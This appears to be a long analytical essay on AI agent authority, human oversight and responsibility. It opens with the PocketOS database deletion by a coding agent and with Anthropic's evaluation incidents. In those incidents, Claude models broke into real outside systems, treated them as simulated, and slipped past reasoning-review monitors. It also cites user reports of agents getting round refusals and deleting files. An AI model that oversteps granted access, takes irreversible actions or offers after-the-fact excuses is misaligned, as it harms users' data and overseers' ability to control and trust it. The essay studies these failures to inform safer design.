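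The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in *staging*, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It then found a token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, a single request to delete a storage volume. Railway's software deleted the volume, which held the live database, without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

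Railway's statement (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) gives the same account of the token and the request. The agent's reasons for deleting the volume are much less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it did so to "fix" the mismatch, and had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This reply is the only evidence for the guess, and neither company offers independent evidence of the motive. A language model can produce a plausible explanation of a mistake even when that explanation is wrong.

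The reply also states that the agent broke every principle it had been given. Crane confirms that the rules it mentions are consistent with those of Cursor and PocketOS. But the longest rule the reply quotes forbids destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, and doesn't mention deleting storage.

| Party | What it controlled | What went wrong there |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Which credential to use, which request to send, whether to ask first | It used a token from outside the task and didn't ask |
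| The founder | Where to keep the token, what the agent could read, whether to keep separate backups | The agent could read the token, and the latest backup he could restore himself was three months old |
| The hosting company | What a token could do, how quickly a deletion took effect, how its own backups worked | One request deleted the data at once and made recent backups unavailable to the customer |

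Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token had unlimited authority and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

Those limits might not have been enough, because they restrict where a token works, and PocketOS needed to limit what the token could do there. A token for managing the live site's domains has to work on the live project, and Abdelwahab doesn't say that a project token would have been blocked from deleting that project's data. The only option he describes as having detailed permissions is for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

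Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a program that sent the same request directly had no such period. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee explains this difference to another customer, who was asking for data from before the evening of 13 April. The employee also points out that the documentation for direct requests described the deletion as permanent. Crane could therefore have found this out, but he had little reason to look it up for a token he used for domains.

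On the Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and PocketOS's customers had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that both Crane and Railway later said the data had been restored.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted by direct request would also be recoverable for 48 hours. Crane had asked instead for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. The recovery window helps even if nobody reads a request properly, as long as someone notices the loss within two days. Crane would have done so easily, since he contacted Railway within ten minutes. The window doesn't help if an agent overwrites data or sends it to the wrong person.

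### A boundary that existed only in the prompt

The PocketOS agent had a valid token, but in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. The incidents happened during cybersecurity tests that should have had no connection to the internet.

Each test gave a model a fictional scenario and told it to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the tests.

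The sentence in the prompt described a barrier but didn't forbid anything, and no prompt listed which systems were off limits. So when a model reached a real website, the sentence was evidence that the website was fake.

| Model | How its written reasoning treated the target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | As a real company that was part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional target | It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data |
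| Claude Mythos 5 | As part of a simulation | It published harmful software, which 15 real systems installed |
| An internal research model | As part of a replica of the internet, and later as real | It entered a company's system, then stopped |

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely.

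In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mostly described the internet as simulated. By September, Anthropic (2026) had changed its view and admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The PocketOS agent's explanation calls for even more caution, because the agent wrote it after the event.

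By then, Anthropic had rerun the models from various points in the incidents with altered evidence. Mythos 5 behaved almost the same when the evidence that the systems were real was clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in favour of continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

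The open connection is the simpler cause and the easier one to fix. Anthropic believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants testers to verify the isolation before every test, state which systems are in and out of scope, and write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims.

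Testers must also confirm that each exercise can be solved, because a model that can't reach its target often looks for another way. This happened in at least two of the incidents. The trouble at PocketOS also began when the agent met an obstacle.

Automated monitoring helps, but its effectiveness depends on what the monitor reads. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

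These results don't show how often an ordinary office agent would do such things, because the models were running without their usual safeguards on tasks that asked them to break into something. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. But in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, that model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is also assessing its own products, although it has signed an agreement with METR, which evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation.

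### What users report

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack, and in 42% of those the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Among reports that gave the relevant details, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, and 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

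| Contributing cause | Reports (of 290) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 168 | A user asks an agent to archive files, and it deletes them |
| The harness | 218 | An agent that can't read a file with one tool reads it with another |
| The user's review | 105 | A user turns on automatic approval for every action |

Many reports had more than one cause. The harness contributed to three-quarters of them, which suggests that a more careful model would solve only part of the problem. But 205 of the reports came from GitHub, a site where programmers report software faults, so the collection may overstate the harness's share. It also can't show how common such accidents are, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

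In 56 reports, the model didn't follow an explicit instruction, sometimes after acknowledging it. In 28 reports, the harness had cut the instruction from the model's working text when it shortened the record of a long session, so a better model couldn't have followed it either.

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user hadn't expected, which they sorted into 23 categories. Agents went beyond the task in 7.5% of the descriptions, took consequential actions without asking in 4.2%, and created unnecessary sub-agents or gave them too much power in 0.6%. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that an agent kept running without making progress.

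However, people can complain only about what they notice. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate the categories, and the users generally expected the more severe ones to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control as the most severe. I'd treat this pattern cautiously, because each category had only 14 to 17 raters, and many were imagining a failure they had never experienced. Those who had experienced a failure tended to rate it as less serious and easier to notice.

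The remedy experienced users mentioned most often was giving the agent better instructions. The 56 instructions that agents ignored or lost suggest that this is a weak defence.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they grant agents. Of the 107 who answered the detailed questions, 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56% would never give it full administrative control of a computer. 98% were more willing to grant permission if the agent could only read. That preference seems sensible, though read access can still expose credentials, since the PocketOS agent got its token by reading a file.

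Several people described agents that stayed within their permissions and still did too much. One person gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it changed others too. Another refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent stopped asking and continued some other way. This person couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Refusing one action doesn't show an agent whether the user objects to the action or to its purpose, so Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users rule out a whole approach.

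### Passing on less authority at each step

Delegation can be safer if each handover passes on only part of the authority, and only for a limited time. This matters most when agents give work to other agents. The hospital might set up a chain like this:

| Who | What they may do | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | See prices and order any consumable, up to $25,000 per order | She leaves the job |
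| Ordering agent | See prices and order gloves or gowns, up to $10,000 per order | Friday evening |
| Price-checking agent | See glove prices | One hour from now |

If P is the set of things the manager may do, and S₁ and S₂ are the sets that the two handovers cover, the price-checking agent may do only what is in all three:

P ∩ S₁ ∩ S₂

The ordering agent therefore can't pass on more permissions than it has. If it told the price-checking agent to order syringes, the system would refuse the order, because S₁ doesn't include syringes. If the manager lost her right to see glove prices, both agents would lose it too.

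Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose a system that works on this principle. Each agent has its own identity, and the system allows an action only if it can trace a chain of delegation back to a user who has the right to the resource involved. The agent must also be working in the right context, such as a particular project. A delegation can also carry conditions, such as an expiry time, a limit on how many times agents may pass the authority on, or a requirement that several people approve.

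Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets an app act for a user within set limits. Ibrahim and Li argue that OAuth suits agents poorly because a token's contents stay fixed once the service issues it, and a chain of agents would need several nested tokens. Their system checks the current state of the whole chain at each request, so a cancelled permission stops working for every agent further down the chain.

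The system can check that a handover is narrower only if someone has defined what "narrower" means. Gloves are a subset of consumables, but no general rule settles whether the right to cancel any order is narrower than the right to place orders of up to $500. Ibrahim and Li leave such comparisons to whoever writes the policy for each field. They support their design with proofs and with speed tests on synthetic data, neither of which shows how many accidents it would prevent.

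A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Giving the agent its own narrow token would not have prevented it if the agent could still read the file containing the founder's broader token. At Anthropic, nobody had delegated any authority over the outside systems, so there were no permissions to narrow, but closing the connection would have kept the models out.

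Narrow authority also doesn't prevent mistakes within its limits. The ordering agent could still buy latex gloves for patients who are allergic to them. Two agents whose permissions are harmless separately could cause harm together, for example if one may read patient records and the other may send email. And if an agent has already sent out a patient's record, an expiry time on its permissions can't undo the disclosure.

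When limits are too narrow, people remove them to get their work done. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off the protection against deleting files so that the agent could clear up some duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

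## Whether a human must have the last word

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do without asking. Many laws and policies also require a person to make the final decision, or at least be able to overrule the machine. The hospital's manager might have the last word on each case because she must approve every glove order. Or she might only be able to change or suspend the rules the software follows when it places orders. Arguments for human authority often support one of these arrangements much better than the other.

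### Four reasons for a human decision

An official can refuse somebody a benefit because a law gave the official that power and can take it away. Nobody gave a model such a mandate, so its decisions seem to need approval from a person who has one. However, that person may have a weaker mandate than an automated rule does. A benefits formula passed by a parliament has more democratic backing than the clerk who applies it, and *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes widespread unease about relying on the personal judgement of unelected officials. This objection applies only to rules that somebody with a mandate chose. No parliament votes on what a language model learns in training, so the model's mandate has to come from whoever decided to use it for a given task, and they must be able to withdraw it. This authority over how the model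 is used doesn't require a person to approve each case.

People also need a way to challenge decisions. Someone who loses a benefit because of a wrong record must be able to reach a person who can listen and change the result. A computer could still make the first decision if a person heard the appeals. But Green points out that this leaves the work of appealing to people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to do it, and that a remedy can be slow. An appeal may be enough for a parking fine, which the city can refund, but it is a poor substitute for a human decision before an eviction.

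The argument from moral judgement concerns cases that fit no rule, such as when two patients need the last dose of a drug. Algorithms follow rules set in advance, and Green accepts that doing justice to individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. But human discretion has a discouraging record. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

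That is good evidence against trusting judges to correct a risk score, but it doesn't show that a machine can decide how much liberty a given reduction in risk is worth. Somebody has to make that trade-off and answer for it, though they could often do so in advance. The objection that rules are too rigid also applies less to a language model, which can respond to a detail in a letter that no rule anticipated. The remaining argument is that some choices between people's interests need a person who can be asked to justify them. That seems right when allocating the last dose of a drug, but excessive when allocating a box of gloves.

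Finally, a person may catch an error that nobody foresaw, as the manager did because she knew about the ward closure. But people also miss many errors, and 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. Green adds that when people overrule algorithms, they usually choose the wrong cases. However, Green also cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of the errors in a risk score that helps them decide which families to investigate. So a human check can work, but whether it does in a particular office depends on what the reviewer knows that the software doesn't.

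### When a car should brake by itself

All four arguments assume that the person has time to decide. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs contributed to a sudden crash in share prices. Flemisch and colleagues give this as an example of machines working at a speed and scale that people could no longer manage.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that a machine should sometimes take authority without waiting for a person to hand it over. In their main example, the car ahead slows sharply and the driver doesn't brake. The driver's car could sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. Its computer works in three steps:

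1. It classifies the traffic as safe or unsafe. It recognises real danger with probability h and mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one with probability f.
2. If it finds danger, it checks whether the driver is braking. If the driver isn't, it detects this with probability n.
3. If it finds both danger and no braking, it warns the driver or brakes. A warned driver responds properly with probability r.

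When the danger is real and the driver isn't braking, the chances of preventing a crash are:

with a warning: h × n × r

with automatic braking: h × n

Since r is at most 1, automatic braking always prevents at least as many of these crashes. When the road is safe and the driver isn't braking, the chance of a false alarm is f × n for both designs. But a false alarm does more harm if the car brakes, because the vehicle behind may hit it.

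Inagaki and Sheridan give no figures, so this example uses hypothetical ones. A fleet of cars has a million moments when the driver isn't braking. In 100 of them, there is a real danger that leads to a crash unless the driver or the computer brakes. The computer detects 95% of these dangers, always detects correctly whether the driver is braking, and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of safe moments. Drivers respond in time to 60% of warnings. When the computer brakes on a false alarm, it causes a rear-end crash one time in 100. False warnings cause no crashes.

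With warnings, drivers avoid 57 of the 100 crashes and 43 happen. With automatic braking, only 5 of the original crashes happen, but about 1,000 false brakings cause 10 new ones, for a total of 15. Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the result:

| Case | Crashes with warnings | Crashes with automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 43 | 15 |
| False alarms in 0.5% of safe moments | 43 | 55 |
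| Drivers respond to 95% of warnings | 10 | 15 |
| Real danger in only 20 of the million moments | 9 | 11 |

More generally, automatic braking leads to fewer crashes if

D × h × (1 − r) > S × f × c

where D and S are the numbers of dangerous and safe moments and c is the chance that a false braking causes a crash. The left side counts the crashes that a warning would fail to prevent and braking would. The right side counts the crashes that braking adds. Because danger is rare, S is enormous compared with D, and even a small f can decide the matter.

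Inagaki and Sheridan note that the computer could reduce f by waiting longer to collect more information. Waiting favours automatic braking over a warning, because a late warning leaves the driver less time to react, while an automatic brake needs little time.

The calculation treats f as a stable average, which it may not be. On Lion Air flight 610, one bad sensor triggered MCAS again and again. If a single fault can turn a rare false alarm into a continuous one, the case for automatic action holds only if people can overpower the machine.

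The case for giving the machine the last word is also weaker when the machine stops a person from acting. Suppose a driver is about to change lanes while a faster car approaches from behind. The computer could warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel so that changing lanes takes more force, or block the change altogether. Blocking prevents the most accidents when the computer is right. But the computer has to infer what the driver intends, for example from glances in the mirror, which is harder than detecting whether a foot is on the brake. If the computer is wrong, blocking stops a safe manoeuvre, whereas the driver can still turn a stiffened wheel.

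Inagaki and two colleagues tested automatic braking and blocked lane changes in a driving simulator where the computer never made a mistake. Drivers accepted the braking well but didn't fully accept the blocked lane change, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine act when they have failed to, but resent one that stops them from doing what they want.

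The hospital's automatic emergency order for a scarce drug on a Saturday night resembles the brake, because it does what the staff would have done if they had been there. The finance department's $25,000 limit resembles the blocked lane change, and it stopped an order that the wards needed. Requiring the manager to confirm a large order twice would be closer to the stiff steering wheel.

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". If that means a person must always decide, automatic emergency braking violates the convention. Inagaki and Sheridan think this shows that the demand for final human authority is too simple. People keep authority over the braking rule, since engineers choose when the car brakes and regulators can make them change it, but the system makes the final decision in the emergency itself.

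### Control without a person at the last step

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer an account of what control consists of if a person can have it without making the final decision. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that choose their own targets, where some critics want a person to decide on every attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a person can control something from far away and long beforehand. They also argue that being present is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

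The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts did. Good results so far don't prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

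The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it is able to do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when the crash happens, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

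"The system" here includes the people in it as well as the software, so the hospital's purchasing can pass or fail as a whole:

| Situation | Tracking: does the order respond to the reasons that matter? | Tracing: does someone both understand the system and know that they answer for it? |
|---|---|---|
| A ward is closing, and the experienced manager cuts the order | Yes, but only because she happened to hear about the closure | Yes, she knows the forecast ignores closures |
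| A ward is closing, and a new manager approves the full order | No | No, the set-up team knows the limit but expects managers to answer for it, and she doesn't know it |
| The gate places a latex order for a ward with allergic patients | No, it would place the same order whatever the allergies | Only if somebody knew that the gate ignores allergies and accepted responsibility for that |
| The model receives a list of closures and places small orders itself, under a manager trained in its limits | Yes, for closures on the list | Yes, although she doesn't see each order |

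The arrangement in the second row fails both conditions even though a person approves the order, while the one in the last row passes for ward closures without anyone's approval. Adding the list and training the manager would give her more control than another "approve" button would.

The second row closely matches an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Programmers know a weapon's limits but expect the commanders to answer for its use, while the commanders accept that duty but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets half of what tracing requires, but nobody is in a position both to see the danger and to feel obliged to prevent it.

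The conditions also help explain the difference between the brake and the blocked lane change. A driver nearly always has reason to avoid hitting the car ahead, but may have a reason for changing lanes that the computer can't detect, such as a child in the road. The driver can still act on that reason if the wheel only stiffens, but not if the computer blocks the lane change.

The account leaves open whose reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that somebody has to settle both questions. The hospital's gate, for example, tracks the finance department's reasons very well but the nurses' badly. A system under meaningful human control can also be used wrongly, as when a commander knowingly launches an unlawful attack with a weapon. Tracing may be too easy to satisfy, since one well-informed engineer at the model's developer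 might meet the definition without having any way to stop an order at the hospital.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as it stood when the EU's highest court interpreted it in 2023, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent can automate the initial decision, but it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

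The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by adding an employee who approves whatever the software produces. The Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to do things such as repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

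The German court that referred the case saw that this would free SCHUFA from having to explain the logic of the score, because it hadn't made a decision. The lender would have to explain its decision but couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would risk circumventing Article 22, and that too low a score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*, the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if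 nobody invokes it. The Court left the German court to examine whether German law provided a valid exception.

In the economists' terms, the lender had formal authority and SCHUFA had real authority, and the Court attached the legal duties to real authority. So when a machine proposes and a person decides, the proposer may legally be the decider. This doesn't affect glove orders, since they aren't decisions about a person. But if the hospital buys software that scores job applicants, and a manager rejects nearly everyone who scores below 60, then by the Court's reasoning the software company may have made those decisions.

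"Strongly" has no numerical threshold, and a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the cases. Even so, Green reports that several regulators' guidelines treat decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Suppose a model is right in 980 of 1,000 cases, and a rule requires people to overrule it in 100. Even if they catch all 20 errors, they must also reverse 80 correct decisions.

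### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act deals less with who makes each decision than with whether people can intervene. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

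The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) also requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A manager with 18 seconds for each decision would hardly have the necessary support, and one who could approve a result but not change or refuse it would lack the authority.

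Neither provision generally requires a person to approve each output. Together they are closer to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions than to a rule that a human must decide, because they require someone who understands the system and can act on that understanding. But a provider can supply a stop button and a clear display without showing that anyone will use them well. Awareness of automation bias is an especially weak protection, since Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

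These duties don't apply yet. The high-risk rules were to apply to uses such as recruitment and credit assessment from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

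| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2028 |

By October, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the amendments keep the Act's core requirements and mainly give organisations more time. A bank that scores loan applicants therefore has to take account of Article 22 now, but of Article 14 only from December 2027. The listed fields don't cover the hospital's glove orders, but they would cover its software for scoring job applicants.

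### Oversight that makes a bad system acceptable

Green doubts that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms protect anyone. Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and related documents on such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. None of the 7 defines "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that people must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on it.

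Green collects evidence against all three. Many officials can already overrule algorithms and tend to do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Seeing a risk score makes people give more weight to risk without noticing. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were.

Green's more serious charge is that ineffective human oversight makes flawed systems acceptable. An agency can praise an algorithm for being more objective than its staff, then answer criticism by saying that the staff make the decisions. Austria's public employment service, for example, promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but defended it as only a "second opinion". Such oversight also shifts blame for errors from the people who chose the system to those who operate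 it.

Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the tool's errors and biases, but allowed judges to consider its scores as long as they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because there is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, and the Court's worries about errors and bias still apply to a score that can.

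The dilemma omits a middle option, since a judge could let a score decide close cases and ignore it in the rest. But the defendant's sentence in a close case would then depend on a tool that the Court itself distrusted, and the ruling did not require evidence that judges could tell which of the tool's scores were accurate.

Green wants governments to stop assuming that oversight works and require agencies to prove it. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the algorithm was, and Green would put police facial recognition among them. For the rest, the division of work would depend on how trustworthy the algorithm is for the task and how much discretion the decision needs:

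| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is not very trustworthy | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| The algorithm is trustworthy | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

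Before having people and an algorithm work together, the agency would have to test the combination, first with ordinary volunteers in a laboratory and then with the officials who would do the job. It would then keep monitoring the results. It would also have to publish its case and win approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this approval on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology.

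The hospital could run such a test by giving several managers 200 past orders with known results, some with the model's proposals and some without, and comparing the cost of the errors that remain. If reviewed orders were no better than unreviewed ones, the hospital could no longer call the manager's approval a safeguard.

### What the rules still protect

The best defence of oversight rules is that these tests can miss rare or unforeseen errors. If one order in 1,000 contains a certain dangerous error, there is an 82% chance that a sample of 200 contains none. Testers also cannot plant an error that nobody has thought of. Testing can show whether a manager catches known kinds of mistake, but she is there partly to deal with unknown kinds. An agency that removed every reviewer who failed to prove their worth in advance might remove the only person able to stop a new kind of failure.

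Oversight rules also give people powers that they would otherwise lack. A nurse who sees latex gloves on order for an allergic patient needs good judgement, the right to stop the order, and a supervisor who can't punish her for the delay. If the law requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, she can cite it. Such a law also gives courts and regulators grounds to reject a token reviewer, and the SCHUFA judgment shows that a court need not treat the person who formally decides as the real decision-maker.

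The evidence against human reviewers is also more mixed than Green's survey suggests. In some of the clinical studies, doctors who rejected an AI's advice were right far more often than wrong. Green accepts that better design might help, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, and doesn't propose letting algorithms run without people. Green's remedy could also create false confidence. A city council that approves a scoring system after a public meeting may understand it no better than the officials who use it, and its approval would make the system harder to criticise.

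Green replies that even perfect reviewers would make an unjust system look respectable. That is a strong argument for banning some uses, but not against having reviewers in systems that are worth having. In those systems, the power to intervene and the claim that intervention works should be judged separately. The hospital can give the nurse the right to stop an order with little downside, without first proving how often she will use it well. But it needs evidence that her interventions work before it uses them as a reason to omit allergy data from the gate.

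## Whether anyone is responsible when each part did its job

A nurse can stop an order that looks wrong, but sometimes nothing looks wrong until it is too late. Suppose the hospital also uses its model to order medicines. The developer has disclosed that about one weekly order in 1,000 is too small to last until the next one. The manager follows a written procedure, comparing each order with the stock record and the list of planned ward closures before approving it. Duplicate orders had filled the storeroom, so the finance department recently added a rule to the ordering system. The system now refuses a second order for the same item within seven days and puts it on a list that finance reviews on Mondays.

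One Tuesday, the model orders too little of an antibiotic. On Thursday it flags the shortage and proposes a second order. The manager approves the order, but the ordering system rejects it. By Saturday the antibiotic has run out, and a patient goes two days without it and suffers lasting harm. The patient's family asks who is responsible. The model has made no more errors than the developer disclosed, the manager has followed the procedure, and the rule has worked as written.

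### Four meanings of "responsible"

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, describes a scientist who drops a tube of poison and kills several colleagues. If she stumbled because a fly got in her eye, she is only causally responsible. If she meant to kill them, she is also morally responsible, which makes her a fitting target for blame or punishment. Her job also gives her role responsibility for safety in the laboratory, which includes checking that the tubes have no cracks. Legal responsibility concerns what a court can impose and doesn't always require blame. Some laws make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer took every care.

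| Sense | What the family might be asking | Answer in the antibiotic case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Who or what helped to bring this about? | The model, the manager, the rule, and the people who chose the model and wrote the rule |
| Role | Whose job was it to prevent this? | The manager had to check orders and finance had to control spending, but perhaps nobody had to make sure that the two together kept the wards supplied |
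| Moral | Whom is it fair to blame? | Nobody obvious |
| Legal | Who has to pay? | It depends on the country, and the family may struggle wherever it has to prove fault |

Accountability is different because it requires two parties. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes it as a relation between an actor and a *forum*, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The forum must be able to question and judge the actor, but someone else may impose any consequences. For example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to pressure the minister. But if no consequences are possible, the actor is only supplying information.

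By this definition, publishing its error rate did not make the developer accountable, because the family can read the figure but can't question anyone about it. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A hospital with open and conscientious staff may have the virtue but lack the mechanism, because there is no body before which the family could question the finance department.

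A forum can also call someone to explain a decision and then judge that the decision was good, so the family may be owed an explanation even if nobody deserves blame.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn will cause some harms for which it is fair to blame nobody. With ordinary products, the user is responsible as long as the product works as the manufacturer specified. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The instructions, even unwritten ones, tell the user what the candle will do and so put her in control of it. For learning machines, the argument runs:

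1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if that person knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
2. The makers of a learning machine lack this knowledge and control. They don't write its behaviour line by line and can't read what a neural network has learned. If it keeps learning in use, its surroundings shape it as well.
3. The operators can't make up for this, because the machine has information that they lack or works too fast for them to follow.
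4. Society will keep using such machines, because simpler programs can't do the same tasks.
5. Therefore some harms will occur for which it is fair to blame nobody.

Matthias describes a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will eventually learn to keep waiting times short. But the lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable, and nobody can predict which passenger they will affect.

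The claim about makers is weaker for the hospital's model if the developer finished training it before delivery. Nobody can read what the model has learned, but the developer could test it once it stopped changing, and got the figure of one in 1,000 that way. Matthias anticipates this reply and dismisses it, because a statistic about lifts in general does not rule out another error.

The claim about operators fits the hospital better than it first appears to, even though a person there checks every order. Matthias discusses a program that detects lung cancer where no pathologist is available, and observes that if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. The person checking the hospital's orders knows nothing about next week's patients that the model doesn't, so she can't tell when an order is too small.

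Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that confusing two meanings of "autonomous" in arguments about responsibility diverts attention from the people who trained the system, set its permissions and decided to deploy it. Engineers use the word for a system that works without a prompt at each step, while philosophers after Kant use it for a being that can set its own moral principles.

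### Blame for choosing the machine

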